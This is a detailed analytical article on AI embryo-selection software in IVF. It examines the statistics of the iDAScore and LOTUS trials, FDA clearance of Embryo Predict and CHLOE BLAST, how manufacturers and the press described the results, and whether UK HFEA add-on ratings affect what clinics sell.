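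On day five, an embryologist graded each patient's embryos by a fixed scheme and recorded which one should be transferred first. A computer then randomly assigned the patient to a group. In the control group, she received the embryologist's choice, and nobody ran the iDAScore software. In the other group, iDAScore scored all her embryos and she received the one with the highest score. Because embryologists recorded their choice before the assignment, knowing a patient's group could not affect how carefully they graded. Patients and their doctors did not learn the group until after the first transfer.

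The intervals for fresh and frozen transfers below come from applying the usual formula to the published counts. The others are the researchers' own.

| Outcome of the first transfer | iDAScore | By eye | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical pregnancy | 248 of 533 (46.5%) | 257 of 533 (48.2%) | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) |
| Clinical pregnancy, leaving out protocol violations | 237 of 500 (47.4%) | 245 of 502 (48.8%) | −1.4 (−7.6 to 4.8) |
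| Live birth | 212 of 533 (39.8%) | 232 of 533 (43.5%) | −3.9 (−9.9 to 2.2) |
| Clinical pregnancy, women over 35 | 85 of 228 (37.3%) | 89 of 228 (39.0%) | −1.8 (−11.1 to 7.6) |
| Clinical pregnancy, fresh transfers | 154 of 320 (48.1%) | 157 of 353 (44.5%) | +3.7 (−3.9 to 11.2) |
| Clinical pregnancy, all embryos frozen first | 94 of 190 (49.5%) | 100 of 163 (61.3%) | −11.9 (−22.2 to −1.6) |

(The counts of live births give a difference of −3.8, so the published −3.9 may be a rounding slip.)

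The main result is inconclusive. The interval reaches −7.7 points, beyond the 5-point margin, so the researchers could not show non-inferiority. It also includes zero, so they did not show inferiority. Adjusting for age, clinic and other characteristics narrowed the interval to between −5.8 and 2.8, which still crosses the margin. The paper's *P* value of 0.62 is for a test of whether the two rates differ at all. A test against the margin gives a *P* value of roughly 0.14, and the researchers needed one below 0.025 to show non-inferiority.

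The top of the interval matters more than the bottom to a patient deciding whether to pay. The upper limit is 4.3 percentage points for pregnancies and 2.2 for births, so the trial is evidence against a gain of 5 points. The earlier estimate for the cost of plain IVF was £220 per percentage point, so even a 2.2-point gain in births would be worth less than £500.

The most worrying result is that the software's choices led to far fewer pregnancies when the clinic froze all of a patient's embryos and transferred one later. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that iDAScore might favour embryos that survive freezing poorly, or that having more embryos to choose from made a difference. The result may also be due to chance. They report three tests of whether the software's effect varied between kinds of patient, and even if it never varied, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one significant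 result. The control group's pregnancy rate, 61.3%, is also remarkably high. The paper describes this comparison as planned in one place and as post hoc in another, so it is harder to know how much weight to give it. Somebody should repeat the comparison, since many patients now have all their embryos frozen.

The 14 clinics averaged about 76 patients each, and their results varied widely. At one clinic the pregnancy rate with iDAScore was about twice the rate with grading by eye, and at another it was less than a quarter of the rate with grading by eye. This variation is consistent with chance. A clinic that judged the software on its own figures could therefore have sincerely reported that the software doubled its pregnancy rate.

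In a side study of 38 patients, choosing an embryo took an average of 21 seconds with the iDAScore software and 208 seconds by eye. That saves about three minutes per patient, or 52 hours a year at a clinic that treats 1,000 patients. The time saved helps a busy laboratory, but it is worth little compared with the cost of an IVF cycle.

### How many patients the trial needed

Illingworth and colleagues partly blame the inconclusive result on an unexpectedly high pregnancy rate, which was 48.2% in the control group when they had expected 35.4%. A sample-size calculation suggests a different explanation. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

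$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,[\,p_s(1-p_s) + p_n(1-p_n)\,]}{(m + d)^2}$$

where *p*ₛ and *p*ₙ are the expected success rates of the standard and new methods, *m* is the margin and *d* is the new method's expected advantage. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval, and the 1.28 to a 90% chance that the trial succeeds if the assumptions are right. The denominator is the squared distance between the expected result and the largest tolerable loss, so halving that distance quadruples the number of patients.

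The trial's entry in the Australian and New Zealand registry, ANZCTR's *Evaluation of the role of an artificial intelligence system (iDA)* (2020), shows that the researchers expected the software to add 5 points. The margin was also 5 points, so the expected result was 10 points above the limit for non-inferiority.

| Pregnancy rate by eye | Assumed effect of the software | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
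| 35.4%, as expected | Gain of 5 points | 494 |
| 35.4%, as expected | None | 1,920 |
| 48.2%, as observed | Gain of 5 points | 524 |
| 48.2%, as observed | None | 2,100 |
| 48.2%, as observed | Loss of 1.7 points | 4,810 |

The researchers calculated that they needed 494 patients per group, raised this to 520 to allow for dropouts, and ended up with 533. That would have been enough even at the higher pregnancy rate if the software had added 5 percentage points. The higher rate therefore did little harm, and the main problem was that the expected gain did not appear. If the two methods were equally effective, a trial of this size had only about a 37% chance of showing non-inferiority, compared with about 40% at the expected pregnancy rate.

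It was optimistic to plan a non-inferiority trial on the assumption that the software was 5 points better than an embryologist. The researchers would have needed about 1,970 patients per group to prove that advantage. The non-inferiority design let them use a quarter as many, but it was unlikely to give a clear answer if the software was only as good as an embryologist.

Illingworth and colleagues estimate that a future trial would need around 7,800 participants in total, which they call impractical. The formula gives the same number if the software performs 1.7 points worse and the test is one-sided at 5%, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. With 1.96, the stricter standard used in their own trial, the total would be about 9,600. Both totals assume that the true loss is the observed 1.7 points, which is only an estimate. If the two methods perform equally well, about 4,200 participants would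 be enough, even at the stricter standard.

In *Can AI pick IVF embryos as well as a human?*, a Medical Xpress article for the public, the researchers also attribute the need for almost 8,000 patients to the high success rates. But the same calculation still gives about 7,100 at the 35.4% success rate they had expected. They conclude that randomised trials, which take years, may not be the best way to study technology that changes this fast. However, a more efficient trial was possible because the software and the embryologists usually agreed.

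### When the software and the embryologist pick the same embryo

In the iDAScore group the researchers knew both choices for 523 women. The software picked the same embryo as the embryologist for 344 of them (65.8%), so it could not have changed the result of their first transfer. Any effect had to come from the other 34.2%. The average effect over all patients is therefore

$$\text{overall effect} = 0.342 \times \text{effect where the choices differ}$$

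For the software to add 5 points overall, its embryo would have had to do almost 15 points better than the embryologist's whenever the two disagreed. That was a lot to expect of a program that its developers had trained on embryos chosen mostly by embryologists. Likewise, a margin that allows a loss of 5 points overall allows a loss of almost 15 points for the women whose embryo the software changes. The observed difference of −1.7 corresponds to about −5 for these women, with an interval from roughly −22 to +13, so the trial provides very little evidence about the cases where the software changes the choice of embryo.

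When a program usually chooses the same embryo as the embryologist, it is harder to prove that the program is better but easier to prove that it is not much worse. A program that copied the embryologist's choice every time would pass any non-inferiority trial that was large enough.

The pregnancy rate was 48.3% where the software and embryologist agreed and 44.7% where they differed. This does not show that the software chose badly when they differed. Those patients may have had embryos that were harder to tell apart or less promising, and nobody knows how the embryologist's choice would have turned out. The control group can't help either, because the clinics did not run the software there. (The Medical Xpress article describes both methods as choosing an embryo for every patient, which does not match the published protocol.)

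Researchers could instead run the software on every patient and randomise only those for whom the two methods choose different embryos. If the methods are equally good and disagree as often as they did here, researchers would need to assess about 1,440 women and randomise about 490 of them to rule out a 5-point overall loss, compared with randomising 4,200 in the usual design. A 490-patient trial is smaller than the one Vitrolife paid for, so the difficulty of running a large trial is a weak excuse for not running another.

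### Other trials of time-lapse selection

Before iDAScore, researchers had tested KIDScore, an older selection program also from Vitrolife. *A double-blind randomized controlled trial investigating a time-lapse algorithm* (Ahlström, Lundin and colleagues, 2022) compared it with choice by eye in 776 patients at ten Nordic clinics. KIDScore needs an embryologist to mark the stages of development on the film, so it saves little time. It changed the choice of embryo for 42% of patients but did not improve the pregnancy rate. The researchers stopped the trial early because the pandemic had slowed recruitment.

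Comparing a time-lapse incubator plus software with an ordinary incubator would mix two possible benefits, better embryo selection and leaving the embryos undisturbed. Two trials separated these by using three groups: an ordinary incubator with embryos chosen by eye, a time-lapse incubator with embryos chosen by eye, and a time-lapse incubator with embryos chosen from the film. The difference between the two time-lapse groups is the effect of choosing from the film instead of by eye.

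One of them was SelecTIMO, a trial of 1,731 couples at 15 Dutch clinics. Kieslinger, Vergouw and colleagues reported it in 2023 in *Clinical outcomes of uninterrupted embryo culture with or without time-lapse-based embryo selection*. A Dutch public funder paid for the trial, and Merck supplied the incubators. The software, Eeva, scored embryos on day three, whereas most clinics now wait until day five. Embryologists used Eeva alongside their own grading, according to *Cost-effectiveness of time-lapse monitoring with or without the use of embryo selection*, a 2026 study based on the same trial.

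The other trial was TILT, which had 1,575 participants in the UK and Hong Kong (Bhide, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical effectiveness and safety of time-lapse imaging systems for embryo incubation*). A charity and Hong Kong research funds paid for most of it. Each centre chose its own time-lapse system. The live birth rate, the main outcome, was 33.7% when embryos were selected using the time-lapse film, 36.6% with the undisturbed incubator alone and 33.0% with standard care.

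The table compares selection by software or film with selection by eye, using pregnancy rates because all four trials report them. The intervals for SelecTIMO and TILT come from the published counts.

| Trial | With software or film | By eye | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDScore | 47.4% | 48.1% | −0.7 (−8.2 to 6.7) |
| SelecTIMO, fresh transfers | 38.2% | 36.8% | +1.4 (−6.1 to 8.8) |
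| TILT | 42.2% | 43.4% | −1.2 (−7.3 to 4.8) |
| iDAScore | 46.5% | 48.2% | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) |

None of these trials could show on its own that the loss was less than 5 points. A pooled estimate, weighted towards the more precise trials, is −0.8 points, with an interval from about −4 to +3, which would meet a 5-point standard for equivalence. This estimate is rough because the trials used different software, transfer days and slightly different definitions of pregnancy. It also cannot establish how well any one product works. Still, four trials with results this close to zero make a large benefit from time-lapse selection unlikely, and they support the HFEA's black rating better than the iDAScore trial does alone.

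Bhide and colleagues overstate what TILT can show when they call it definitive and the only trial large enough to detect a meaningful difference in live births. They planned the trial to detect a rise from 26.5% to 35.25%, almost 9 percentage points. Their confidence interval for the full time-lapse package against standard care runs from −5.85 to 7.25 points, so it does not exclude the 5-point gain that would make a £1,075 add-on worth its price.

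Few newer trials have appeared. Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, counts two completed multicentre trials of AI embryo selection, iDAScore's and LOTUS. LOTUS, which tested software that reads still pictures, met its non-inferiority margin, but Chang could cite only a conference report of it. Another registered trial, *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026), will combine AI ranking with a test of the DNA that embryos shed into the surrounding fluid, in 520 patients who are 35 or older or have had repeated miscarriages. Its main outcome is live birth, which is a better measure than clinical pregnancy. But if the birth rate is around 40%, a trial of that size is likely to detect an effect only if the new method adds about 12 percentage points.

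### Why software does better on old records than in trials

Before the iDAScore trial, published comparisons made it seem that software would easily beat embryologists. *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists* (Salih, Austin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 20 studies, gave the accuracy figures quoted earlier, 81.5% for AI and 51% for embryologists. Scientific American used a 2023 review's accuracy findings to suggest that AI "might do better" at choosing embryos.

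The reported median of 81.5% comes from only four studies, with accuracies of 67%, 75%, 86% and 97.5%, and the correct median of those figures is 80.5%. One program predicted live birth and another clinical pregnancy, while the review lists the 97.5% program as one that graded the embryo's appearance. All 20 studies in the review were retrospective, and only three scored above 7 out of 10 on a checklist for bias. Salih and colleagues considered the studies too different for a fair comparison.

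A more basic problem is that these four programs used information about the patient as well as pictures of the embryo. Age strongly affects the chance of pregnancy, so a program that knows a patient's age can predict quite well which patients will become pregnant. But age does not help to choose between one patient's embryos, because they all come from a woman of the same age. A program that considered only age would correctly rate a 30-year-old's chances above a 43-year-old's, but it would give all of the 30-year-old's embryos the same score.

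Researchers still publish results of this kind. *Clinical evaluation and predictive model development of AI-based non-invasive embryo selection*, a retrospective study of 300 cycles from September 2026, reports accuracy above 84%. Its predictors of success include the woman's age and a hormone level that indicates how many eggs she has left. The embryo score was the strongest predictor of pregnancy, but the 84% does not measure how well the program ranks one woman's embryos.

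In a better retrospective test, researchers take pairs of embryos, one that succeeded and one that failed, and see how often the software and the embryologists pick the successful one. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*, from April 2026, did this with 1,681 pairs and 20 embryologists. The software was right 70.1% of the time and the embryologists between 64.2% and 68.9%, so the software's advantage was between 1 and 6 points, compared with 30 in the 2023 review. For the clinics that recorded live births, the software scored 67.6% and the best embryologist 67.4%.

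Even a real advantage of this size would have a smaller effect on pregnancies. Suppose a patient has two embryos, each with an independent 48% chance of a pregnancy. The choice matters only if exactly one of them would succeed, which happens about half the time (2 × 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.50). If the software picks the right embryo 4 points more often than the embryologist in those cases, it adds about 2 points to the pregnancy rate. The gain might be somewhat larger with more embryos to choose from. A trial would need about 13,000 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. The retrospective and trial results may therefore be compatible, because the software could be slightly better at ranking without making a difference that a trial of 1,066 women could detect.

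### Why the order of transfer hardly changes total births

The trials mostly measured the first transfer, which is where ranking should help most. Simple arithmetic supports Dirican's point that reordering cannot raise the total chance of a baby. If a patient's embryos have chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₖ of leading to a birth, and she goes on until one succeeds or none are left, her total chance is

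$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

The order in which embryos are transferred does not change a patient's overall chance of success. If she has three embryos with chances of 50%, 30% and 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 68.5% in any order. But she needs an average of 1.85 transfers if the clinic starts with the best embryo, and 2.53 if it starts with the worst. Each transfer avoided spares her a fee, some weeks of waiting and possibly a miscarriage.

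The formula assumes that patients use every embryo they need and that embryos do not deteriorate. A better order could still matter for patients who stop early. SelecTIMO would have detected part of this effect, because Kieslinger and colleagues also counted ongoing pregnancies over 12 months. The rates were 50.8% with Eeva, 50.9% with the undisturbed incubator alone and 49.4% with standard care.

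Software can also affect total births if it decides which embryos to keep. In the iDAScore trial, clinics froze embryos that met their usual criteria, and in the software group they could also freeze others that scored 5 or more. Patients in that group had an average of 4.8 embryos frozen, against 4.1 in the control group. Part of the gap may be chance, since the software group started with slightly more blastocysts. The extra embryos might lead to a few more babies, or just to more failed transfers, and the trial did not follow patients long enough to find out. A clinic that used low scores to discard embryos would risk losing some that could have become babies.

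### How the maker, reviewers and critics describe the result

Vitrolife's brochure about the trial, *Revealing the potential* (2024), advertises "similar clinical pregnancy and live birth rates" and evaluation that is ten times faster. The speed claim is sound, and the observed pregnancy rates were similar. But the brochure gives the study's title, which includes the words "non-inferiority trial", without mentioning that the researchers could not show non-inferiority. It also quotes a Vitrolife manager, a co-author of the paper, as saying that the software saves time "without compromising clinical outcomes", which the trial was meant to establish and did not. Another co-author suggests in the brochure that the software could shorten the time to pregnancy, which the trial did not measure.

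Vitrolife went further in the title of a recorded talk, *iDAScore for embryo selection*, which continues "First RCT [randomised controlled trial] confirms deep-learning AI effectiveness". The trial confirmed that the software is fast, but a customer would probably take "effectiveness" to mean that it helps people have babies.

Critics have overstated the result in the other direction. EuroFertile's *AI vs Embryologists* says in its headline that a trial funded by the manufacturer found that its product "Didn't Work". The trial did not show that either, since the true effect could be a small gain. EuroFertile's criticism of conflicts of interest is better supported. Two of the trial paper's authors were Vitrolife employees with shares in the company and pending patents on iDAScore, and a third was a former employee who held a patent. These interests would be a bigger concern if the result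 had been favourable. European Scientist made a similar error about SelecTIMO in the headline *New IVF method less effective and more expensive than conventional method*, since the pregnancy rates were almost identical.

Reviewers have been more careful, though they have made some errors. Dirican calls the iDAScore result "sobering" and advises clinics to present such software as a way to save work rather than to improve fertility, which is fair. But Dirican adds that the AI group "was not inferior either", which readers could take to mean that the trial proved the software safe to adopt. Dirican also gives the 208 seconds as the time per embryo, when it was the time per patient, which makes the saving look several times larger.

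Chang writes that iDAScore failed non-inferiority "across all age groups", although the trial was far too small to test each age group separately. Chang concludes from the different outcomes of the iDAScore and LOTUS trials that buyers should judge each product on its own evidence. The advice is sensible, but the argument for it is weak, because two equally good products can differ by chance in whether they meet a non-inferiority margin.

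Journalists tended to report the two pregnancy rates without the uncertainty. National Geographic described the software as "nearly as good as humans at grading embryos". Progress Educational Trust's *AI system for embryo selection tested on IVF patients* reported that the results were "not significantly different". This is correct, but many readers will take it to mean "the same".

One sentence could have prevented most of these misreadings: for every 100 women, letting iDAScore choose the first embryo could mean anything from 8 fewer pregnancies to 4 more. Vitrolife could fit that sentence into its current brochure.

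## Permission to sell compared with proof of benefit

On 15 May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Embryo Predict, software that scores embryos from a still picture. According to the evidence summary that the FDA (2026) published with its decision, the data do "not support improved clinical pregnancy outcomes" compared with standard care. US law allowed the clearance because the maker had to show only that its software was as safe and effective as an older device, which nobody had shown to help patients have babies.

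### How the US clears a device

The FDA usually requires full premarket approval for devices in its riskiest class. Many others can take a simpler route called 510(k), after a section of US law. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a company must notify the agency at least 90 days before it plans to start selling a device, then wait until the FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.

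The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may use different technology if the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness. Clearance "does not in any way denote official approval", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), and a company that gives the impression of official approval breaks the law.

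The predicate for Embryo Predict was Eeva, the time-lapse system that later featured in the Dutch SelecTIMO trial. Eeva films embryos for their first few days and predicts which will become blastocysts by day five. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Eeva System*, which created the category for such devices, describes the original study, in which five embryologists predicted which embryos from 54 women would become blastocysts, first from the usual grades and then with Eeva's output as well. With Eeva they recognised 76% of the embryos that would stop growing, up from 39%, but only 45% of those that would become blastocysts, down from 72%. One of the FDA's precautions was that Eeva's value for predicting implantation and live birth "has not been evaluated".

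SelecTIMO tested newer versions of Eeva. Within a year, 48.7% of couples in the Eeva group had conceived a pregnancy that led to a live birth, against 48.2% with standard care, according to *Cost-effectiveness of time-lapse monitoring with or without the use of embryo selection*. Eeva cost an estimated €237 more per couple. Kieslinger and colleagues concluded that clinics could not justify charging patients for time-lapse monitoring without trials that prove it works.

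Embryo Predict, made by the US company Alife Health, also does a different job from Eeva, which tries to predict whether an embryo will become a blastocyst. Embryo Predict analyses one microscope picture of an embryo that is already a blastocyst, adds the woman's age and the day of growth, and gives a score between 0 and 1. The FDA nevertheless accepted that the two have the same intended use, because both give an embryologist extra information for choosing an embryo. The review took 14 months, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database.

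### What the European CE mark certifies

Embryo Predict already had a CE mark, which Alife Health (2025) announced in October 2025. With this mark, a manufacturer declares that its product meets the requirements of EU law. For most software that informs treatment, an independent organisation called a notified body must first check the manufacturer's evidence and quality controls. The manufacturer has to show that the device performs as intended and that its benefits, which can consist of helping doctors to manage patients, outweigh its risks. It does not need a randomised trial showing that patients do better with the device than with standard care.

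EU law requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk class of device. Ranking software is unlikely to be in either group, so patients usually cannot see what evidence supported its CE mark.

Alife's announcement called the mark an "approval" and said that the software ranks embryos by their "likelihood of resulting in a clinical pregnancy". The FDA's summary describes the same score as "not a direct prediction of clinical pregnancy". Higher scores were associated with more pregnancies in Alife's trial (area under the curve about 0.72), but some of that association may come from the woman's age, which is used to calculate the score.

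Alife also sells Embryo Predict in the UK. The HFEA has no rating for software that works from a still picture, so a UK patient could learn that the product has a CE mark but not how SCAAC would judge its evidence.

### The LOTUS trial

Alife's main evidence for the FDA was LOTUS, a randomised trial at seven US clinics between 2022 and 2024. In the control group, embryologists chose embryos by eye. In the other group, they graded the embryos by eye, then looked at the software's scores and could override its ranking. They overrode it for 25 of the 133 women in the main analysis, and 19 of those 25 became pregnant. LOTUS therefore tested embryologists working with the software, whereas in the iDAScore trial the software chose by itself.

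With Embryo Predict, 97 of 133 women (72.9%) had a clinical pregnancy, compared with 102 of 150 (68.0%) in the control group. The difference was 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.7 to 15.6). The trial met its goal of non-inferiority because the lower end of that interval was within the 10-point margin. These pregnancy rates are much higher than those in the iDAScore trial, probably because LOTUS took only women with at least eight eggs and some had genetically tested embryos.

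LOTUS did not show that the software increases pregnancies, although a true gain of 4.9 percentage points would be worth having. A trial would need about 3,600 women to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Adding LOTUS to the four trials pooled earlier gives a combined estimate of about −0.3 points, with an interval from roughly −3 to +3, which hardly changes the overall result. The FDA's summary does not report the number of live births, although all of them must have been known by the time of the decision.

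### The women left out of the analysis

LOTUS enrolled 444 women, but the main analysis covers only 283. Alife excluded the other 161 (36%), mainly because they did not have a transfer or did not have at least two suitable embryos to choose from. Excluding them is reasonable in principle, since ranking software cannot help a woman who has only one embryo to transfer.

The clinics assigned women to groups before this choice of embryos, and nobody was blinded. An embryologist who knew a woman's group might unintentionally have been more or less generous in judging which of her embryos were suitable, and that judgement could determine whether she was included in the analysis. The iDAScore researchers avoided this problem by confirming that each patient had at least two early blastocysts before randomisation, and then analysing all 1,066 patients.

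LOTUS shows no direct sign of bias. The two groups in the main analysis were similar in age and weight, and chance could easily explain why one had 150 women and the other 133. But the result is fragile, because adding ten women who did not become pregnant to the software group would have lowered its pregnancy rate to 67.8% and eliminated the advantage. The FDA's summary defines four sets of women for analysis but gives pregnancy rates for only one, so readers cannot check whether the advantage holds in the others.

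The trial's planned enrolment also grew while it was running. The original plan was for 230 women and no data monitoring committee, according to Alife Health's *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool* (2022), an early registry entry that uses the software's former name. By April 2024 the planned number was 440, according to a later version of the entry. Enlarging a trial does no harm if the people who decide on it don't know which group is ahead. The FDA's summary does not explain the increase.

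### ROVER and its imaginary patients

Alife's second study, ROVER, used records of 438 embryos that clinics had already transferred. Researchers arranged the embryos into sets for 1,257 imaginary patients, matching the embryos in each set for age group, race and genetic testing. Embryo Predict and five embryologists then each picked one embryo from every set.

The software's picks had led to a pregnancy 62.3% of the time, and the embryologists' picks 61.0%. The difference was 1.3 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.9, so the software again counted as non-inferior. This design lets researchers see the outcome of both choices when the software and an embryologist disagree. However, the embryos in a set came from different women, so some failures may have had more to do with the woman than the embryo. The published interval for the software's rate was also calculated as if the 1,257 sets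 were independent, although the same 438 embryos appear in them repeatedly.

A bigger problem is that 62.6% of the 438 embryos had led to a pregnancy, so if each embryo appeared about equally often, picking at random would have done as well as the software and slightly better than the embryologists. ROVER shows that Embryo Predict was not much worse than the embryologists' choices, which seem to have been no better than chance on these embryos.

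The most favourable result comes from 255 sets in which all five embryologists agreed and the software disagreed. The software's picks had a pregnancy rate of 63.1%, compared with 54.5% for the embryologists' picks. The summary calls this a statistically significant improvement, but a note under a later table says not to infer significance from such secondary comparisons. The software's rate is also close to the average for all the embryos, so the gap seems to come more from poor picks by the embryologists than from good picks by the software.

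### Swapping the margins

LOTUS met its margin and the iDAScore trial did not, but LOTUS allowed a loss of 10 points and the iDAScore trial only 5. The difference in outcome therefore does not by itself show that Embryo Predict is the better-proven product. The table applies both margins to both trials. The *P* values come from the published counts, and the threshold for non-inferiority is again 0.025.

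| Trial | Difference in points (95% interval) | With a 5-point margin | With a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | +4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) | Not shown (*P* = 0.03) | Non-inferior (*P* = 0.003) |
| iDAScore | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | Not shown (*P* = 0.14) | Non-inferior (*P* = 0.003) |

If the two companies had swapped margins, LOTUS would have missed its target and the iDAScore trial would have met its own, without any change in the data. (LOTUS would only just have missed. Some trials use a looser threshold of 0.05, and by that standard it would have met the 5-point margin too.)

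The trials do not show that one product is better than the other. LOTUS's estimate is 6.6 points higher, but the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +19. Chang relied on the contrast between the two verdicts, which comes from the margins.

A wider margin allows a much smaller trial. If the pregnancy rate is 68% and the software makes no difference, researchers need about 1,830 women per group for a 90% chance of meeting a 5-percentage-point margin, and about 460 per group for a 10-point margin. LOTUS had fewer women per group than either figure. On the same assumptions, it had about a 44% chance of meeting its 10-point margin and would have had about a 14% chance of meeting a 5-point one.

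### How to justify a margin

The FDA's summary gives no reason for choosing 10 points. A 10-point loss is large by this field's standards. Kieslinger and colleagues planned SelecTIMO to detect a gain of 7.5 points, and the TILT researchers planned for almost 9. It would be odd to treat a 10-point loss as tolerable when a 7.5-point gain is considered worth a large trial.

A non-inferiority margin should at least be smaller than the benefit of the standard method, because otherwise a worthless replacement could pass. Suppose a patient has two suitable embryos, each with an independent 60% chance of a pregnancy. Exactly one of them would succeed in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An embryologist who picks the right one in two-thirds of those cases, roughly the accuracy found in the study of 1,681 embryo pairs, achieves a pregnancy rate of 68%, the same as LOTUS's control group. Choosing by coin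 toss achieves 60%. This is 8 points lower, so a coin toss would be non-inferior under a 10-point margin but not under a 5-point one.

The margin should also reflect what patients get in return for the risk. iDAScore saves laboratory time, which might justify a slightly lower chance of pregnancy if clinics passed the savings on to patients. Embryo Predict is meant for use after an embryologist has graded the embryos, so it adds a step. It may make choices more consistent, but it is hard to see why a patient would accept any reduction in the chance of pregnancy for that, let alone 10 points.

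As with iDAScore, any overall loss would fall only on the women for whom the software changed the choice of embryo. In ROVER, the software disagreed with each embryologist in about 37% of sets. If the same were true of real patients, a 10-point margin would allow a loss of about 27 points for those women. LOTUS was supposed to record how often the software and the embryologist preferred different embryos, but the summary reports only how often embryologists overrode the software.

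Researchers should publish the margin and their reasons for choosing it before they have any results. Anyone who had seen the LOTUS data could have picked 6 points, which sounds strict, and still declared success. The early registry entry for LOTUS lists the main outcome but no margin. Regulators could reduce the temptation to choose a margin that fits the results by asking companies to state the smallest margin their data would meet, which was 5.7 points for LOTUS and 7.7 for the iDAScore trial.

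### From the summary to the press release

Alife Health (2026) announced the clearance thirteen days later, quoting its chief executive, Melissa Teran: "Today, that work is validated." The announcement mentions the randomised trial but omits the pregnancy rates, the margin and the clearance summary's statement that the data do not support improved pregnancy outcomes. Alife must have known about that statement, because companies draft these summaries and the FDA reviews them.

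"Validated" could mean only that the trial met its goal, and Alife did not say outright that the software leads to more pregnancies. Alife Health's later release, *RSC Bay Area Is First in the Nation to Deploy FDA-Cleared AI* (2026), came closer to that claim. Issued jointly with a Californian clinic that took part in LOTUS, it says that the clinic's quick adoption turned the clearance "directly into patient benefit". The clinic's laboratory director, Oleksii Barash, calls a trial of this kind "the gold standard of evidence". But LOTUS was designed to rule out a loss of 10 points, not to show a benefit.

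### CHLOE BLAST

The same release wrongly calls Embryo Predict the first FDA-cleared AI tool for assessing embryos. The FDA had cleared CHLOE BLAST, from the Israeli company Fairtility, nine months earlier. Innolitics' *CHLOE BLAST* (2025) reproduces the FDA's documents, including the rules for this category of device. The rules require clinical evidence that a device can "predict embryo development" and do not mention pregnancies.

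Fairtility's evidence came from films of 703 embryos from 59 women whose treatment was already over. Five embryologists predicted which embryos would become blastocysts, then predicted again at least two weeks later with the software's score. For embryos of good or fair quality, their predictions that an embryo would become a blastocyst were right 57% of the time without the score and 63% of the time with it.

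The official test of success was easier to pass than this comparison. Fairtility only had to show that predictions made with the score were better than chance, meaning an odds ratio above 1. The embryologists' odds ratio was 3.77 without the score and 5.67 with it, so they would have passed even if the software had added nothing.

| | Eeva | CHLOE BLAST | Embryo Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | Film of the first days | Film up to day three | Still picture from day five, six or seven |
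| Gives | High or low chance of becoming a blastocyst | Score for the chance of becoming a blastocyst | Score from 0 to 1 for a blastocyst |
| Main clinical evidence | Predictions for embryos from 54 women | Predictions for embryos from 59 women | Randomised trial, 283 women analysed |
| Influenced treatment in the study | No | No | Yes |

Becoming a blastocyst is a distant surrogate outcome. In the iDAScore trial, fewer than half of first transfers led to a pregnancy, even though the embryos had grown for five days. Predicting which embryos will become blastocysts is also of limited use to the many clinics that grow them all until day five and can see the result for themselves.

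### What clearance tells a patient

All three products have the FDA's permission to be sold, so a patient cannot tell from the phrase "FDA-cleared" whether the evidence is a randomised trial or a set of old films. The phrase does mean that the company has tested its software and that the FDA found no new kind of risk. LOTUS recorded no adverse events caused by the device, but that is only partly reassuring. If software picks the wrong embryo, the result is a failed transfer, which nobody would report as an injury, so the harm would show up only in a comparison of pregnancy or birth rates.

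The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main US professional body in the field, asks for more than the FDA does. ASRM's *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) recommends proceeding "with caution" and calls for well-designed trials, or alternative methods, before clinics adopt AI to choose embryos. It says the advantages of AI grading so far are "purely to benefit workflow", and it warns about clinics that advertise unproven benefits to get ahead of competitors.

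ASRM suggests two reasons why selection software has disappointed in trials. Programs may work less well at clinics that did not supply their training data, or grading by eye may already be so good that software can add little. LOTUS offers some evidence against the first explanation, at least for Embryo Predict, whose scores predicted pregnancy equally well at the two clinics that had supplied training data and the five that had not.

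The opinion says that the iDAScore trial "showed no harm" from letting software choose embryos, which could mislead doctors because the trial could not rule out a loss of almost 8 pregnancies per 100 women. It also says that, before AI is widely adopted, studies should test whether it improves live births, time, safety, errors and cost. It does not discuss LOTUS, but the LOTUS results published by the FDA do not settle any of these questions. According to Alife Health (2026), a second large US clinic network had begun to introduce Embryo Predict by July 2026.

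## Whether public ratings change what clinics sell and patients buy

UK clinics are allowed to sell an add-on whatever colour rating the HFEA gives it. A black or red rating can therefore reduce sales only if patients see it, understand it, believe it over competing advice and decide not to buy, or if clinics lose something by ignoring it. No study has isolated the effect of the ratings on what clinics sell or patients buy. Indirect evidence on each step suggests that any effect has been modest.

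### How many patients see a rating

In the HFEA's 2024 survey, 48% of the patients asked about their extras had read information on its website beforehand. The share was 34% in the *National Patient Survey 2021* (2022), which asked specifically about information on add-ons. Both figures are probably too high for patients in general. According to the *Quality and Methodology Report* (2025), the HFEA recruited respondents through its own website and social media, with help from patient organisations. People who follow a regulator online are more likely than others to have read its advice.

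The HFEA also limited this question in the 2024 survey to people who had used an extra or weren't sure whether they had. The 48% therefore leaves out the patients who matter most here, such as someone who read that time-lapse imaging has no effect and bought no extras. The HFEA runs the survey every three years and could easily ask everybody next time.

Clinics are supposed to point patients to the ratings, but only 27% of the same group said their clinic had referred to the HFEA's information on add-ons. Some of the others had probably used acupuncture or supplements that the clinic did not sell, and some may have forgotten.

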